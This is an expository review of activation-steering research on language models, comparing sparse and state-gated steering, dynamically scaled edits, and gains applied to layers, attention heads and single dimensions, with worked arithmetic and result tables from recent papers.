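They also tried steering the first 32 or 64 tokens as a block, which they call stochastic block steering. At the same p, scattered steering usually had a larger effect. For fear on Llama at p = 0.5, its gain was roughly twice that of a 32-token block. The comparison is biased against the block in two ways, so it may not contradict the evidence that early tokens matter most.

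Scattered steering edits each token with probability p, so every answer gets some edits. Block steering applies that probability once per answer, so at p = 0.5 half of the answers get no steering, and the rest are edited only inside the window. In the Gemma experiments at p = 0.5, scattered steering edited 49% of the generated tokens, whereas the 32-token window covered only 13%.

The researchers report these actual percentages in an appendix. The table groups their Gemma results by the share of tokens the software really edited.

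| Tokens steered | Schedule | Reduction in toxicity | Gain in fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | Scattered | 0.122 | 0.012 |
| 13% | First 32 tokens | 0.105 | 0.050 |
| 15% | First 64 tokens | 0.068 | 0.052 |
| 29% | Scattered | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| 27% | First 32 tokens | 0.230 | 0.070 |
| 26% | First 64 tokens | 0.108 | 0.092 |
| 49% | Scattered | 0.237 | 0.108 |
| 53% | First 64 tokens | 0.232 | 0.135 |

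The window did better on fear in every group, but neither schedule was consistently better on toxicity. Many of the differences are no larger than the standard deviations (about 0.01 to 0.04), but scattered steering no longer has a clear advantage.

The averages in this table still include the answers that the coin flip left unsteered. Dividing each average by p gives a rough estimate for the steered answers alone. For the 32-token window, that estimate is a drop in toxicity of 0.20 to 0.26 and a rise in fear of 0.08 to 0.12. Steering that window in every answer would cover about 30% of the tokens, and scattered steering of a similar share reduced toxicity by 0.193 and raised fear by 0.055. Always steering the opening window would therefore probably do at least as well as scattered steering, though nobody has run that experiment here.

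The choice of strength is also a problem for both schedules. Eshraghi and colleagues chose the strength that worked best when they steered every token, and used it for all the sparser settings. But a model usually tolerates a stronger edit at fewer positions, and in their tests the best strength rose as p fell. Sparse steering would presumably have kept more of the effect than they report if they had tuned the strength for each setting.

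### Equal budgets and equal effects

Steering only half the tokens at the same strength halves the total amount of steering, so the effect should shrink and the text should become more fluent, whichever tokens are skipped. To show that skipping tokens helps, an experiment would have to compare steering half the tokens at full strength with steering all of them at about half strength. If both give the same effect and the same fluency, skipping tokens has no advantage over lowering the strength.

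Suppose constant steering makes 80% of answers polite and lowers accuracy by 10 points, while a gate that edits half the tokens makes 60% polite and lowers accuracy by 4 points. These numbers do not show which method is better, because constant steering could also be used at a lower strength. The gate is better if constant steering, weakened until it also makes 60% of answers polite, still lowers accuracy by more than 4 points.

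A comparison of steering methods has to hold something constant. Editing the same number of tokens at the same strength shows whether one way of choosing tokens beats another. Matching the methods' effects and comparing how much capability the model loses shows which method a user should prefer. A third option is to allow the same capability loss for each method and compare the effects. The number of edited tokens matters little by itself in practice, because an edit takes almost no computation, so a user has no reason to edit fewer tokens unless doing so improves the text.

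### Steering the tokens that are off target

Random gating pays no attention to the text, and some of its edits go to tokens that already show the desired behaviour. In *Right Token, Right Time* (2026), Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues try to spend the same budget better. They read the model's state at the steered layer just before a possible edit and measure how far it points in the desired direction:

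sₜ = hₜ · u

Here u is the steering vector scaled to length 1, with its sign reversed if the aim is to suppress something. A high s means the token's activation is already far along the intended direction. Computing s takes one multiplication and one addition per dimension, about a millionth of the computation the model does per token.

Their simpler gate, Contrastive Feature Projection, is memoryless. It steers a token whenever s is at or below a threshold τ:

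mₜ = 1 if sₜ ≤ τ, otherwise 0

The researchers adjust τ on separate texts until the gate edits the desired share of tokens. They do this with steering on, because each edit changes the states the gate reads later.

The other gate, Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering, also takes recent tokens into account. It first converts s into standard deviations above or below its average, ŝ = (s − μ)/σ, and then computes

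eₜ = s* − ŝₜ

ēₜ = (1 − β)ēₜ₋₁ + βeₜ

pₜ = p₀ + κₚeₜ + κᵢēₜ, limited to between 0 and 1

The error e is the distance from a target level s*. The second line keeps a running average of past errors, weighted toward recent ones. The gate then steers the token with probability pₜ. The gains κₚ and κᵢ set how strongly the current error and the average affect that probability, and the researchers adjust p₀ to meet the budget. This design is called a proportional-integral controller. A thermostat can use it to respond to both the current temperature and how long a room has been cold.

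The default settings are s* = 0.75, β = 0.2, κₚ = 1 and κᵢ = 0.2. The table applies them to five made-up tokens with p₀ = −0.46, which gives an average probability of 40%. With a threshold of −0.28, the memoryless gate also steers 40% of the tokens. For simplicity, the example ignores each edit's effect on later tokens.

| Token | ŝ | Error e | Running average ē | Feedback gate steers with probability | Memoryless gate |
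|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Leaves alone |
| 2 | −0.30 | 1.05 | 0.21 | 0.63 | Steers |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 | Leaves alone |
| 4 | −0.35 | 1.10 | 0.35 | 0.71 | Steers |
| 5 | −0.27 | 1.02 | 0.49 | 0.66 | Leaves alone |

Token 2 is an isolated dip, while token 5 continues a drift that began at token 4. Token 5 is slightly closer to the target than token 2, so the memoryless gate skips it. The feedback gate is more likely to steer token 5 than token 2 (0.66 against 0.63) because the running average has grown. The difference is small because the current error has five times the weight of the average. With these settings, the feedback gate is mostly a memoryless gate with some randomness added.

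### Results with the budget held constant

The researchers compared these gates with random steering and with gates that use other signals. Two of those other gates steer where the model is uncertain about the next token, and another steers where the sparse autoencoder reproduces the state accurately. All of them used the same vector, layer and strength. In the toxicity and emotion tests, every gate edited a share of tokens within 4 percentage points of the intended budget, so their effects can be compared fairly.

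The two new gates had the largest effect in all six combinations of model and task. When the fewest tokens were steered, their effect was two to three times that of random steering or the uncertainty gates. On the emotion tasks, the feedback gate steered about half the tokens and kept 89% to 92% of the effect of constant steering. As more tokens were steered, the gates' effects became more similar because they increasingly edited the same tokens.

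Taking past errors into account adds less than reacting to the current one. In a separate test on Gemma, with half the tokens steered and continuations of 64 tokens, random steering reduced toxicity by 0.12. Reacting only to the current error reduced it by 0.21, and reacting to the running average as well reduced it by 0.24. The standard deviations are about 0.02, so the final gain of 0.03 is not much larger than the noise.

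Eshraghi and colleagues also steered the models on 200 everyday instructions from the AlpacaEval collection. A judge model compared each steered answer with an unsteered one, and a win rate above 50% means it picked the steered answer more often than the unsteered one. The table shows Gemma's results with a nominal budget of half the tokens.

| Gate | Less toxic: win rate | Less toxic: perplexity | More fearful: win rate | More fearful: perplexity |
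|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50.1% | 30.2 | 40.7% | 33.1 |
| Uncertain next token | 54.0% | 28.1 | 42.6% | 31.9 |
| Accurate autoencoder | 53.4% | 27.0 | 47.3% | 30.2 |
| Memoryless | 57.1% | 24.5 | 46.9% | 27.1 |
| Feedback | 56.2% | 23.9 | 44.6% | 25.4 |
| Every token | 43.2% | 41.2 | 38.4% | 48.6 |

Unsteered answers had a perplexity of 23.0, so the two new gates did the least damage to fluency, but they did not always have the best win rates. The memoryless gate usually had a higher win rate than the feedback gate. With a 20% budget, the uncertainty gate scored highest on the toxicity task with one of the two judges, but it had also changed the behaviour very little, so a quality score is of little use without a measure of the effect achieved.

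The methods may not have edited the same share of tokens in this test. The researchers set the thresholds using texts from the toxicity and emotion tasks, and they report the share of edited tokens for those tasks only. Ordinary instructions rarely lead to toxic text, so a gate that detects toxic states may have edited far fewer than half the tokens. Leaving harmless text alone would be an advantage in use, but it would mean that the fluent answers came partly from making fewer edits, not only from choosing better tokens. This objection applies less to the fear results, because the gate was calibrated on neutral text, and the new gates also preserved fluency there.

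Constant steering looks particularly bad in the table, but it ran at the same strength as the sparse gates. The test does not show how it would compare at a lower strength that had the same effect as the gates.

### What the stability proof covers

A gate that reacts to the model's state forms a loop, since each edit changes later states and those states determine later edits. Such loops can overcorrect and swing back and forth. Eshraghi and colleagues prove that theirs settles down if alignment follows a simple linear rule:

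ŝₜ₊₁ = φŝₜ + (1 − φ)b + gmₜ + noise

Here φ is the share of a token's alignment that carries over to the next token, b is the level without steering, and g is how much an edit raises the next token's alignment. With the default settings, their condition reduces to g ≤ φ. If 60% of the alignment carries over, the condition holds as long as one edit raises the next token's alignment by no more than 0.6 standard deviations. The researchers do not report measuring φ or g, so it is unknown whether their models meet the condition.

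The proof also assumes that the formula for pₜ always gives a value strictly between 0 and 1. With κₚ = 1, a change of one standard deviation in alignment changes the probability by 100 percentage points, so if alignment is roughly normally distributed, at most about 38% of tokens can fall between the limits. In the five-token example, two tokens hit the lower limit. The proof therefore describes a controller whose probability changes less sharply with alignment than in the experiments.

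Even where it applies, the result concerns only how steady the alignment signal is. It shows that if p₀ stays fixed, the running average reduces the remaining error without removing it, but the researchers readjusted p₀ for each setting to meet the budget. In the linear model, every edit has the same effect, so over a long text any way of distributing the same budget would give practically the same average alignment. The better results at equal budgets must come from differences in how strongly tokens respond to steering, which the linear model leaves out.

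### Letting the state set the strength as well

Herbster and colleagues use the state to decide both whether to edit and by how much. They train a classifier to separate honest from dishonest answers, or compassionate from dismissive ones, and take its boundary b as the threshold. If a token's state has a component ρ along the steering direction (scaled to length 1), and ρ is below b, the software makes one of two edits:

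Steer-to-Target-Projection: αₜ = target − ρ

Steer-to-Mirror-Projection: αₜ = 2c(b − ρ)

The target in the first formula lies among the good examples. Setting c = 1 in the second formula moves the state as far above the boundary as it was below. Neither method changes a token whose state is already above the boundary.

Suppose the boundary is 4 and the target is 7. A token at 1 moves to 7 with either method. A token at 3.5 also moves to 7 with the first method, but mirroring moves it only to 4.5. Mirroring therefore moves borderline tokens less. Fixed-strength steering with α = 6 would move these two tokens to 7 and 9.5, and would push a token already at 8 to 14.

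Both methods, like fixed-strength steering, largely restored honesty and compassion. The three differed more in their side effects. Fixed-strength steering reduced capability the most, mirroring was the most robust, and steering to a target reduced capability only in the honesty experiments on Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers had set each method to express the trait as strongly as possible while keeping at least 90% of the coherence of a well-behaved model. The comparison therefore holds the loss of coherence roughly constant, but not the number of edited tokens. This is more useful to someone choosing a method than a comparison with equal numbers of edited tokens, but it doesn't separate the benefit of skipping tokens from the benefit of adjusting the strength.

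Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replace the threshold with a sliding scale. At each steered layer, a classifier estimates the probability g, between 0 and 1, that a token belongs to undesired text, and the software mixes the original and the steered state accordingly:

h′ = (1 − g)·h + g·T(h)

T can be any steering method. If T adds αv, the formula becomes h′ = h + gαv, so a token with g = 0.9 gets almost the full edit and one with g = 0.05 gets hardly any. The researchers trained the classifier on only 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences. Individual tokens had no toxicity labels, so they trained it on the average state of each sentence and then applied it to single tokens.

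They tested many strengths and plotted toxicity against MMLU score and against perplexity on Wikipedia text. At any given level of toxicity, the adaptive version preserved more capability than the same method at uniform strength. They also compared the lowest toxicity each method could reach without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering the MMLU score by more than 3%. The table gives the toxicity of the models' output in per cent. CAST, MERA and AlphaSteer are earlier methods that also adapt to the input.

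| Method | Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | Gemma 2, 2B | Qwen 2.5, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| The same, dynamically scaled | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| MERA | 13.2 | 4.6 | 15.3 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4 | 6.9 | 16.3 |

Dynamic scaling helped in all three models, but adapting to the input does not always help. On Gemma, plain contrastive activation addition outperformed all three earlier adaptive methods, and on the larger Qwen model it outperformed two of them.

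The capability tests use harmless text, for which the classifier has learned to keep the gate closed. They show that the gate usually stays closed when it should, but not what happens to the text when it opens. In one example, the researchers steered a model away from bananas, a harmless stand-in for toxicity, and asked it to continue a fairy tale about an old man with two sons. With uniform steering, the model began to write about computer code, whereas with dynamic scaling it continued the tale. But when the prompt was about a monkey that loved bananas, the gate opened and dynamic scaling damaged the text, producing "He lives in the file" and similar phrases. The strength was twice that of the uniform version, which may partly explain the damage.

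## What amplifying a whole layer does

Nearly every edit described so far adds something to the model's state, usually a steering vector. If a layer already pushes the text in the wanted direction, a researcher could instead amplify that layer by multiplying its activations by a single number. This requires no contrasting examples and no search for the right heads or neurons. The effect depends on what the software multiplies.

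### Three edits that are easy to confuse

Suppose a layer receives the stream h = (3, 4) and adds the update u = (4, −3), so the stream leaves the layer as (7, 1). The table treats the layer as a single step.

| Edit | Calculation | Stream after the layer |
|---|---|---|
| None | h + u | (7, 1) |
| Stream gain: double the stream entering the layer | 2h + u | (10, 5) |
| Layer gain: double only what the layer adds | h + 2u | (11, −2) |
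| Add the vector v = (0, 2) across the full width | h + u + v | (7, 3) |

The two gains have opposite effects. Doubling the stream makes the result more like the old state, while doubling the update makes it more like the update. The size of the added vector doesn't depend on either gain.

You can easily apply the wrong gain by accident, because many software libraries treat the whole stream after a layer as that layer's output. In those libraries, code that doubles "the output of layer 12" also doubles everything that layers 1 to 11 added to the stream.

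### A gain on the stream weakens the later layers

In the table, doubling the stream left the update u unchanged. This is because of the normalisation before each attention or feed-forward part. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, by Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), writes the common form of this step, for a stream with d dimensions, as

norm(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. Doubling h also doubles its length, so the two cancel, and norm(gh) = norm(h) for any positive gain g. The effect of a stream gain at one token position then follows step by step:

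1. The next part of the network receives norm(gh), which equals norm(h), so it adds the same update u₁ as before.
2. The stream is now gh + u₁, which equals g(h + u₁/g).
3. Normalisation removes the g in front again. The following part therefore works from h + u₁/g and adds its own update u₂, which gives g(h + u₁/g + u₂/g).
4. This repeats up to the last layer, where the final normalisation removes the g one last time.

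The model therefore makes the same prediction as if every later update at that position were multiplied by 1/g. In practice, normalisers add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, so the match is not quite exact. The equivalence does not hold in older designs that normalise after each addition instead of before each part.

In the example, (10, 5) points the same way as h + u/2 = (5, 2.5). The update turns the stream by 45 degrees without an edit, by about 27 degrees with a gain of 2, and by about 6 degrees with a gain of 10.

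The next layer therefore receives exactly the same input with a stream gain as without one, so the behaviour doesn't stand out more to it. The gain only makes what is already in the stream harder for later layers to change. That could help if those layers were suppressing the behaviour, but it would also weaken everything else they do.

With a very large gain, the later layers stop affecting the prediction at that position, and the model predicts the next token from h alone. Researchers use the same calculation, called the "logit lens", to see what a model would predict partway through its layers. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (Lys, Gripon and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found later layers typically refine these rough predictions rather than replace them. A strong stream gain should therefore give a less refined prediction, especially if applied early in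 the network.

After the last layer, a stream gain is harmless because there are no later updates for it to weaken. Multiplying the state after the final normalisation instead multiplies every token's score, which is the same as lowering the sampling temperature. The model picks the highest-scoring token more often, but which token scores highest does not change.

### A gain on one layer's update

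A layer gain does strengthen the layer, but it strengthens everything the layer adds. Lu, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination*, give each attention head its own gain just before the model combines the heads. If O₁ is the output of head 1 and W₁ the part of the output matrix that belongs to it, the attention update becomes

g₁O₁W₁ + g₂O₂W₂ + … for all heads

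If all the gains are equal, they factor out of the sum, and the update gets longer without changing direction.

In a toy steering example, one head adds 3 along the wanted direction, another adds −2, and the remaining heads add 4 in an unrelated direction.

| | Helpful head | Opposing head | Total, wanted direction | Total, off-target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3 | −2 | 1 | 4 |
| Layer gain of 2 | 6 | −4 | 2 | 8 |
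| Gain of 2 on the helpful head | 6 | −2 | 4 | 4 |

A layer gain of 2 raises the wanted total from 1 to 2, but also the off-target total from 4 to 8. Raising the wanted total to 4 would take a gain of 4, which would also raise the off-target total to 16. If the helpful head added only 2 and the opposing head added −3, a gain of 2 would lower the wanted total from −1 to −2.

The off-target part may be useful, such as by carrying the grammar or the subject of the sentence, but amplifying it can still cause problems because the later layers learned to work with its usual size. A layer gain does little harm when the heads mostly agree. If two heads added 3 and 2 in the wanted direction and the rest added 0.5 off-target, a layer gain of 2 would give 10 in the wanted direction and 1 off-target, and amplifying only the helpful heads would hardly be better. The same arithmetic applies to the neurons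 of the feed-forward part.

Lu and colleagues' experiments fit this picture, though they did not scale whole layers. In models that take both images and text, they amplified early-layer heads that attend mainly to the image (gain 1.16) or later-layer heads that attend mainly to the text (gain 1.30). For the text-focused heads, amplifying about 50 to 150, roughly 6% of the total, gave strong results. Performance gradually declined as they loosened the selection towards 18%, which they attributed to dilution by less useful heads. However, the extra heads were by design a worse match for the selection criteria, and 18% is still far from all the heads. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) works at a finer scale, applying gains to single dimensions.

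### A few enormous activations

The toy example treats all dimensions alike, but in real models a few have far larger activations than the rest. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that the largest activation in a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B was about 2,600, while the median was 0.2. These very large activations occur in only two of the stream's dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, and their values hardly vary from one text to another.

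The model depends on these activations. When the researchers set four of them to zero, average accuracy on five tests fell from 69% to 37%, close to guessing on several of the tests. When they set the four to their usual values instead, accuracy stayed the same. The experiment didn't test what happens when a gain doubles these activations.

Doubling these activations along with everything else probably does little in the middle of the network. They already make up almost the whole state at those tokens, so the state looks much the same after normalisation. Doubling them causes problems near the end. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in Llama 2 7B, the feed-forward part of layer 2 writes these activations into the stream, and the feed-forward part of layer 31 removes them by adding nearly the same values with the opposite sign.

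If a stream gain of 2 comes between these layers, an activation of 2,600 becomes 5,200. Layer 31 works from the normalised state, so it should still subtract about 2,600, which leaves about 2,600 when the activation would normally have returned to its ordinary range. A layer gain of 2 on layer 31 instead leaves a remainder with the opposite sign, 2,600 − 5,200 = −2,600. Either remainder would dominate the model's prediction at that token. This is inferred from the arithmetic, and an experiment could check it by comparing predictions at the first full stop with and without the gain.

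How much this matters depends on which tokens the software edits. The prediction at a prompt's first token is rarely of interest, and an edit limited to generated tokens doesn't change that token. But in Mistral-7B and LLaMA2-70B, these activations also occur at punctuation and at words such as "and" and "of", which are common in generated text. In such models, amplifying the layer only at generated tokens could still sometimes enlarge these activations.

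The exact place of the gain matters too. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how these activations arise by giving LLaMA-3.2-1B random sequences of five tokens. At the first token, dimension 894 of the input to an early feed-forward part had a value of 8.8, and no other dimension reached 2. At the other four tokens, dimension 894 stayed between about −0.8 and 1.0. The feed-forward part produced enormous outputs only at the first token.

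To check that dimension 894 was the trigger, they fed random numbers into this part of the network. Moving the largest number to dimension 894 produced enormous outputs, while moving it to dimension 0 or 1742 did not. They also proved that when the input at dimension 894 is large, the output grows with its square. In all six models they tested, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters, a single dimension triggered the effect, though its position differed between models.

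The effect of a gain of 2 around such a feed-forward part therefore depends on where it is applied. It leaves the part's output unchanged if applied before the normalisation, makes the largest outputs about four times as big if applied between the normalisation and the feed-forward part, and doubles all outputs if applied after the feed-forward part.

### Gains on several layers

If a gain on one layer has too little effect, someone might scale several consecutive layers. Stream gains compound across these layers, because the first layer's update is multiplied by every gain and the last layer's only by its own. With a gain of 1.1 at each of 30 layers, the first layer's update is scaled about 16 times as much as the last one's (1.1²⁹ ≈ 16). With a gain of 2 at each of ten layers, the factor is 512.

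Layer gains don't multiply in this way, because each update is scaled only once. If every layer in the network gets the same gain g, the total is

h₀ + g(u₁ + u₂ + …) = g(h₀/g + u₁ + u₂ + …)

where h₀ is the vector that represents the token at the start. By the derivation above, the prediction is the same as if the software had only divided h₀ by g. Turning up every layer equally thus weakens the original token relative to everything the model computes from it, and has no other effect.

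The updates can still amplify each other. In the earlier illustration of constant steering, each layer increased a push by a tenth, so a push of 2 grew to about 5.2 over ten layers. If each layer had a gain of 2, it would increase the push by a fifth, and the push would grow to about 12.4. These numbers are only an illustration, but amplifying several consecutive layers requires smaller gains than amplifying one.

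### Learning one gain for each place

Experiments that multiply a whole layer by a single gain are scarce. The closest is activation scaling, which Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, developed to find out which parts of a model matter for a task. They learn one number α for each layer and each token position:

h′ = h(1 + βα)

Here h is the output of the attention part, the output of the feed-forward part, or the whole residual stream after the layer. The gain 1 + βα applies to all of h, not to selected heads or dimensions. Setting β to 0 turns the edit off, and setting it to −1 reverses it.

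Training aims to make the model prefer the correct answer when β = 1 and the wrong one when β = −1, while keeping the probabilities of all unrelated tokens the same and most α values close to zero. The researchers used two artificial tasks. In one, the prompt falsely states that the capital of Germany is Paris and then asks for the capital, so the model has to choose between Berlin and Paris. In the other, the model has to complete "When Anne met with Tom, Tom gave the book to" with the right name.

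For comparison, they learned a separate steering vector for each place. They trained both gains and vectors with many different settings on GPT-2 Small and looked for the best trade-offs between flipping the answer and leaving other tokens alone. About half of the best trade-offs came from each method. Gains need far fewer numbers. With one edit per layer and position, a 19-token prompt in GPT-2-XL requires 912 numbers for gains and 1,459,200 for vectors.

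The results were less favourable to gains in one setting that they examined more closely. They measured the shortfall, which is how far the intended answer's score remained below its rival's, summed over both directions of the switch, so 0 is perfect. On new prompts with the same wording, the shortfall was 1.57 for gains and 0.12 for vectors. Letting the gain depend on the activation it multiplied reduced the shortfall to 0.30. All three methods did much worse on prompts with different wording, with shortfalls of 2.1 to 2.7.

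These results show that a gain across the full width of a layer can steer a model precisely when applied at the right layers and tokens. They don't support turning up one layer at every token, because the learned gains varied across layers and tokens. In GPT-2-XL, for example, they strengthened the residual stream at the name the model should predict and weakened it at the other name. Since GPT-2 also normalises the stream before each attention and MLP block, these gains must have worked by changing how much later layers could alter the state at each name. Each task required predicting only one token, and the largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, so the method's effect on longer text from current models is unknown.

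### Running layers more than once

Running a layer twice gives indirect evidence about the effect of amplifying it. If the second pass adds roughly the same update u as the first, running the layer twice on input h gives about h + 2u, the same as a gain of 2. The match is rough because the second pass starts from the first pass's output.

Lys and colleagues repeated ranges of layers in models that had not been trained with repeated layers. In Gemma 2 2B, they ran each possible range three times and tested the model on WinoGrande, which requires working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. Every repeated range lowered the score from the unaltered model's 68.75%, in some cases almost to chance. They suspect that repetition produces activations outside those that later layers received in training.

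They then averaged the repeated states with the ordinary one. With one extra pass, this gives the average of h + u and roughly h + 2u, which is like a layer gain of 1.5. With averaging, the best range, layers 10 to 13, raised the score to 69.53%. Across six tests and two sizes of Gemma, simple averaging improved 10 of 12 scores. Each improvement was at most 1 percentage point and within its margin of error. But random noise of the same size usually lowered the scores, so the improvements are probably not just luck. On Llama 3 8B, averaging improved only two of five scores. Gemma 2 normalises each part's output as well as its input, which may make it more tolerant of repetition.

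Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) ran a stronger test of repetition in *Transformer Layers as Painters*. They replaced a growing number of Llama2-7B's middle layers with copies of the centre layer, and performance soon dropped to random guessing. This did more damage than any other change they tried, including leaving those layers out altogether, so the copies themselves did harm beyond the loss of the layers they replaced.

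In the same study, repetition helped in one situation, where the researchers ran the middle layers side by side on the same input and averaged the results. This made the model worse, but running the whole group three times in a row recovered much of the loss. With ten layers, averaging reduces each layer's update to a tenth of its normal size. The best number of runs rose roughly in proportion to the number of layers in the group, as one would expect if repetition made up for the smaller updates. Three runs did not help when the group had only one layer and averaging had shrunk nothing.

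Training can also prepare a model for repetition. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) reports that repeating middle layers consistently improved models that had layers added during training. In *One Model, Two Paths*, Shen, Zhao and Li (2026) trained a model to work both with and without repeated middle layers, and found that training only with repetition made the model worse without it. Layers evidently adapt to the size and number of the updates they usually receive, which is a reason to keep gains small in a model trained without them.

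None of these experiments compares a gain on a whole layer with a gain on a few heads inside it. Researchers who scale activations usually pick the components first. Examples in the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) include neurons for a particular language and features linked to reflection. A researcher could easily run the missing comparison on one layer of a chat model by separately amplifying the whole layer, the heads that promote the behaviour, and the same number of randomly chosen heads, adjusting each gain until all three change the behaviour equally. The differences in accuracy and fluency would then show how much the choice of heads matters.

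## Amplifying or steering selected heads, neurons and dimensions

Amplifying only some parts of a layer requires a way to choose them. Some researchers train classifiers to find them, some learn a separate gain for each part, and others count how often an activation differs between good and bad examples. The parts can be single dimensions, single neurons or whole attention heads, which often have 128 dimensions each.

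### Ranking heads with probes

Inference-time intervention, the 2023 method by Li and colleagues, chooses heads with probes. A probe is a small classifier that tries to read one piece of information from an activation. Here, each probe receives the output of a single head and has to tell true statements from false ones. If it succeeds, that head's output carries information about truth. The researchers rank the heads by the accuracy of their probes and shift only the top ones, at every decoding step:

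oₕ′ = oₕ + αvₕ for the chosen heads, and oₕ′ = oₕ for all others

Here oₕ is the output of head h, and vₕ is a steering vector for that head, such as the difference between its mean activations on true and false statements. Like contrastive activation addition, this edit adds a vector, but it affects the residual stream only through the chosen heads.

The method is more selective when it changes fewer heads. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, which used it as a baseline, allowed between 2 and 64 heads. In Llama-2-7B, 32 heads contain 32 × 128 = 4,096 dimensions, as many as contrastive activation addition changes at one layer. Averaged over five tests of reading, common sense and arithmetic, the two methods' scores differed by at most 0.5 percentage points in each of three models, and neither method was consistently better. Choosing heads with probes therefore had no clear advantage over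 moving the full stream along one vector, though these tests did not measure truthfulness, which Li and colleagues designed the method to improve.

### One gain for each head

Removing a head measures what it contributes, whereas a probe only measures what its output contains. In *SEAL*, Lee, Seok and colleagues (2025) removed heads one at a time to find out why models lose track of details in long texts. In their main test, the model reads a long list of labelled lines, each containing a number, and must then give the number for one label. LongChat-7B, a model built for texts of up to 32,000 tokens, scored 98% with 9,000 tokens of input but only 32% with 31,000.

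Removing a single head sometimes raised or lowered accuracy by about 20 points or more. The researchers then scaled whole groups of heads. Multiplying the outputs of all the harmful heads by 0.9 raised accuracy at 31,000 tokens from 32% to 56%, while doing the same to the helpful heads lowered it sharply. Scaling the harmful heads by 0.9 and the helpful ones by 1.1 worked best.

Dimensions within a single head can also have opposite effects. Removing head 18 in layer 1 helped more than removing any other head, and most of that benefit came from one of its 128 dimensions, which the researchers call channels. Removing that channel alone raised accuracy by 12 points, but removing some of the others made the model worse.

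Testing every channel this way for every task would take too long, so SEAL learns the gains by gradient descent. One version learns a gain for each head (1,024 in LongChat-7B), and the other learns one for each channel (131,072). Training used 50 artificial examples with the same format as the task but random content, and took about 40 minutes on one GPU for the longest inputs. The table gives retrieval accuracy at the longest input tested for each model.

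| Model | Input tokens | No gains | One gain per head | One gain per channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongChat-7B | 31,000 | 32% | 80% | 88% |
| Mistral-7B | 31,000 | 94% | 100% | 98% |
| Vicuna-7B | 16,000 | 64% | 84% | 98% |
| LongChat-13B | 16,000 | 60% | 92% | 96% |
| Vicuna-13B | 16,000 | 42% | 94% | 94% |

All these scores are multiples of 2%, so there were probably about 50 questions per length, and small differences between the two versions mean little. The difference was clearer on a harder task, finding the most common words in a text of 64,000 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.1% without gains, 21.8% with one gain per head and 95.7% with one per channel.

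In one example, the right answer was 24819, but LongChat-7B wrote 24856. After "248", some heads carried the right number and raised the score for 1, but other heads raised the score for 5 by more. Gains on the heads lowered the score for 5 and raised the score for 1, and gains on the channels put 1 clearly ahead.

The training examples could also have helped by teaching the model the answer format, but this is unlikely to be the main reason, because putting a solved example in the prompt raised LongChat-7B's score only to 50%. The gains are fairly specific to their task. Gains learned for finding common words also helped with finding frequent words, but not with tracking the values of variables. LongChat-7B's MMLU score hardly changed (42.5% without gains, 42.3% and 42.2% with them), but this is weak evidence about how the gains affect longer answers.

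### Folding the gains into the weights

Because these gains are the same for every token, the software doesn't have to apply them while the model runs. A head's output is a weighted sum of values, and each value is a matrix W multiplied by an earlier token's normalised state x. A gain g can therefore move from the output into the matrix:

g · (a₁Wx₁ + a₂Wx₂ + …) = a₁(gW)x₁ + a₂(gW)x₂ + …

The attention weights a₁, a₂ and so on stay the same. With one gain per channel, each row of W gets its own gain. In models where several heads share the same values, Lee and colleagues put the gains into the matrix that combines the heads' outputs.

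After this step the model runs at its original speed, but the edit is now a change to the weights, though a very small one. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains small additional matrices, needed about 4,000 times as many numbers as using one gain per head. Both methods scored 80% on LongChat-7B's longest inputs.

### Raising useful heads without lowering others

Lu and colleagues argue that a few heads dominate the result and most have little influence. They therefore consider it best to amplify useful heads enough to join the dominant group and leave all others at a gain of 1.

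Image-focused and text-focused heads can be found by measuring attention, without any training. In one model, heads in layers up to 7 counted as image-focused if they gave the image at least 22% of their attention, and heads from layer 3 upwards counted as text-focused if they gave it at most 1%. Across three models and five tests, editing the selected heads raised accuracy by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and the time to answer 200 questions rose from 101 seconds to about 103.

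Their argument works for heads that are merely irrelevant, since turning those down would achieve little, but it works less well for heads that do harm. In SEAL's experiment, turning harmful heads down by a tenth raised accuracy from 32% to 56%. In the earlier example with one head adding 3 and another adding −2, halving the second would double the total from 1 to 2 without increasing the off-target part. But attention to images or text doesn't show which heads do harm, so someone who has only that measure has good reason to leave the other heads alone.

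Another result from Lu and colleagues suggests that a group of heads that does harm when amplified alone can help when amplified with another group. On MathVision, a set of maths problems with pictures, the model R1-Onevision scored 33.5% unedited. Amplifying only its image-focused heads gave 33.9%, amplifying only its text-focused heads gave 29.6%, and amplifying both gave 39.1%. Testing heads one at a time may therefore be misleading. SEAL avoids this problem by learning all its gains together.

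### One dimension against its whole head

*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* argues that even a single head is too coarse a target. Each of a head's dimensions controls a fixed vector, and these vectors favour different words, so steering the whole head strengthens helpful and harmful vectors together.

To test this, the researchers edited the seventh head in layer 27 of Llama-2-7B-Chat in several ways and scored the model on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. One of the methods, SADI, scales heads whose activations differ between right and wrong answers. The table shows the six conditions.

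| Edit | Accuracy on BoolQ |
|---|---|
| None | 70.52% |
| Inference-time intervention on the head | 71.56% |
| SADI on the head | 73.70% |
| One dimension at a time | Some higher than unedited, some lower; dimension 84 reached 74.53% |
| Four helpful dimensions together | Higher than dimension 84 alone |
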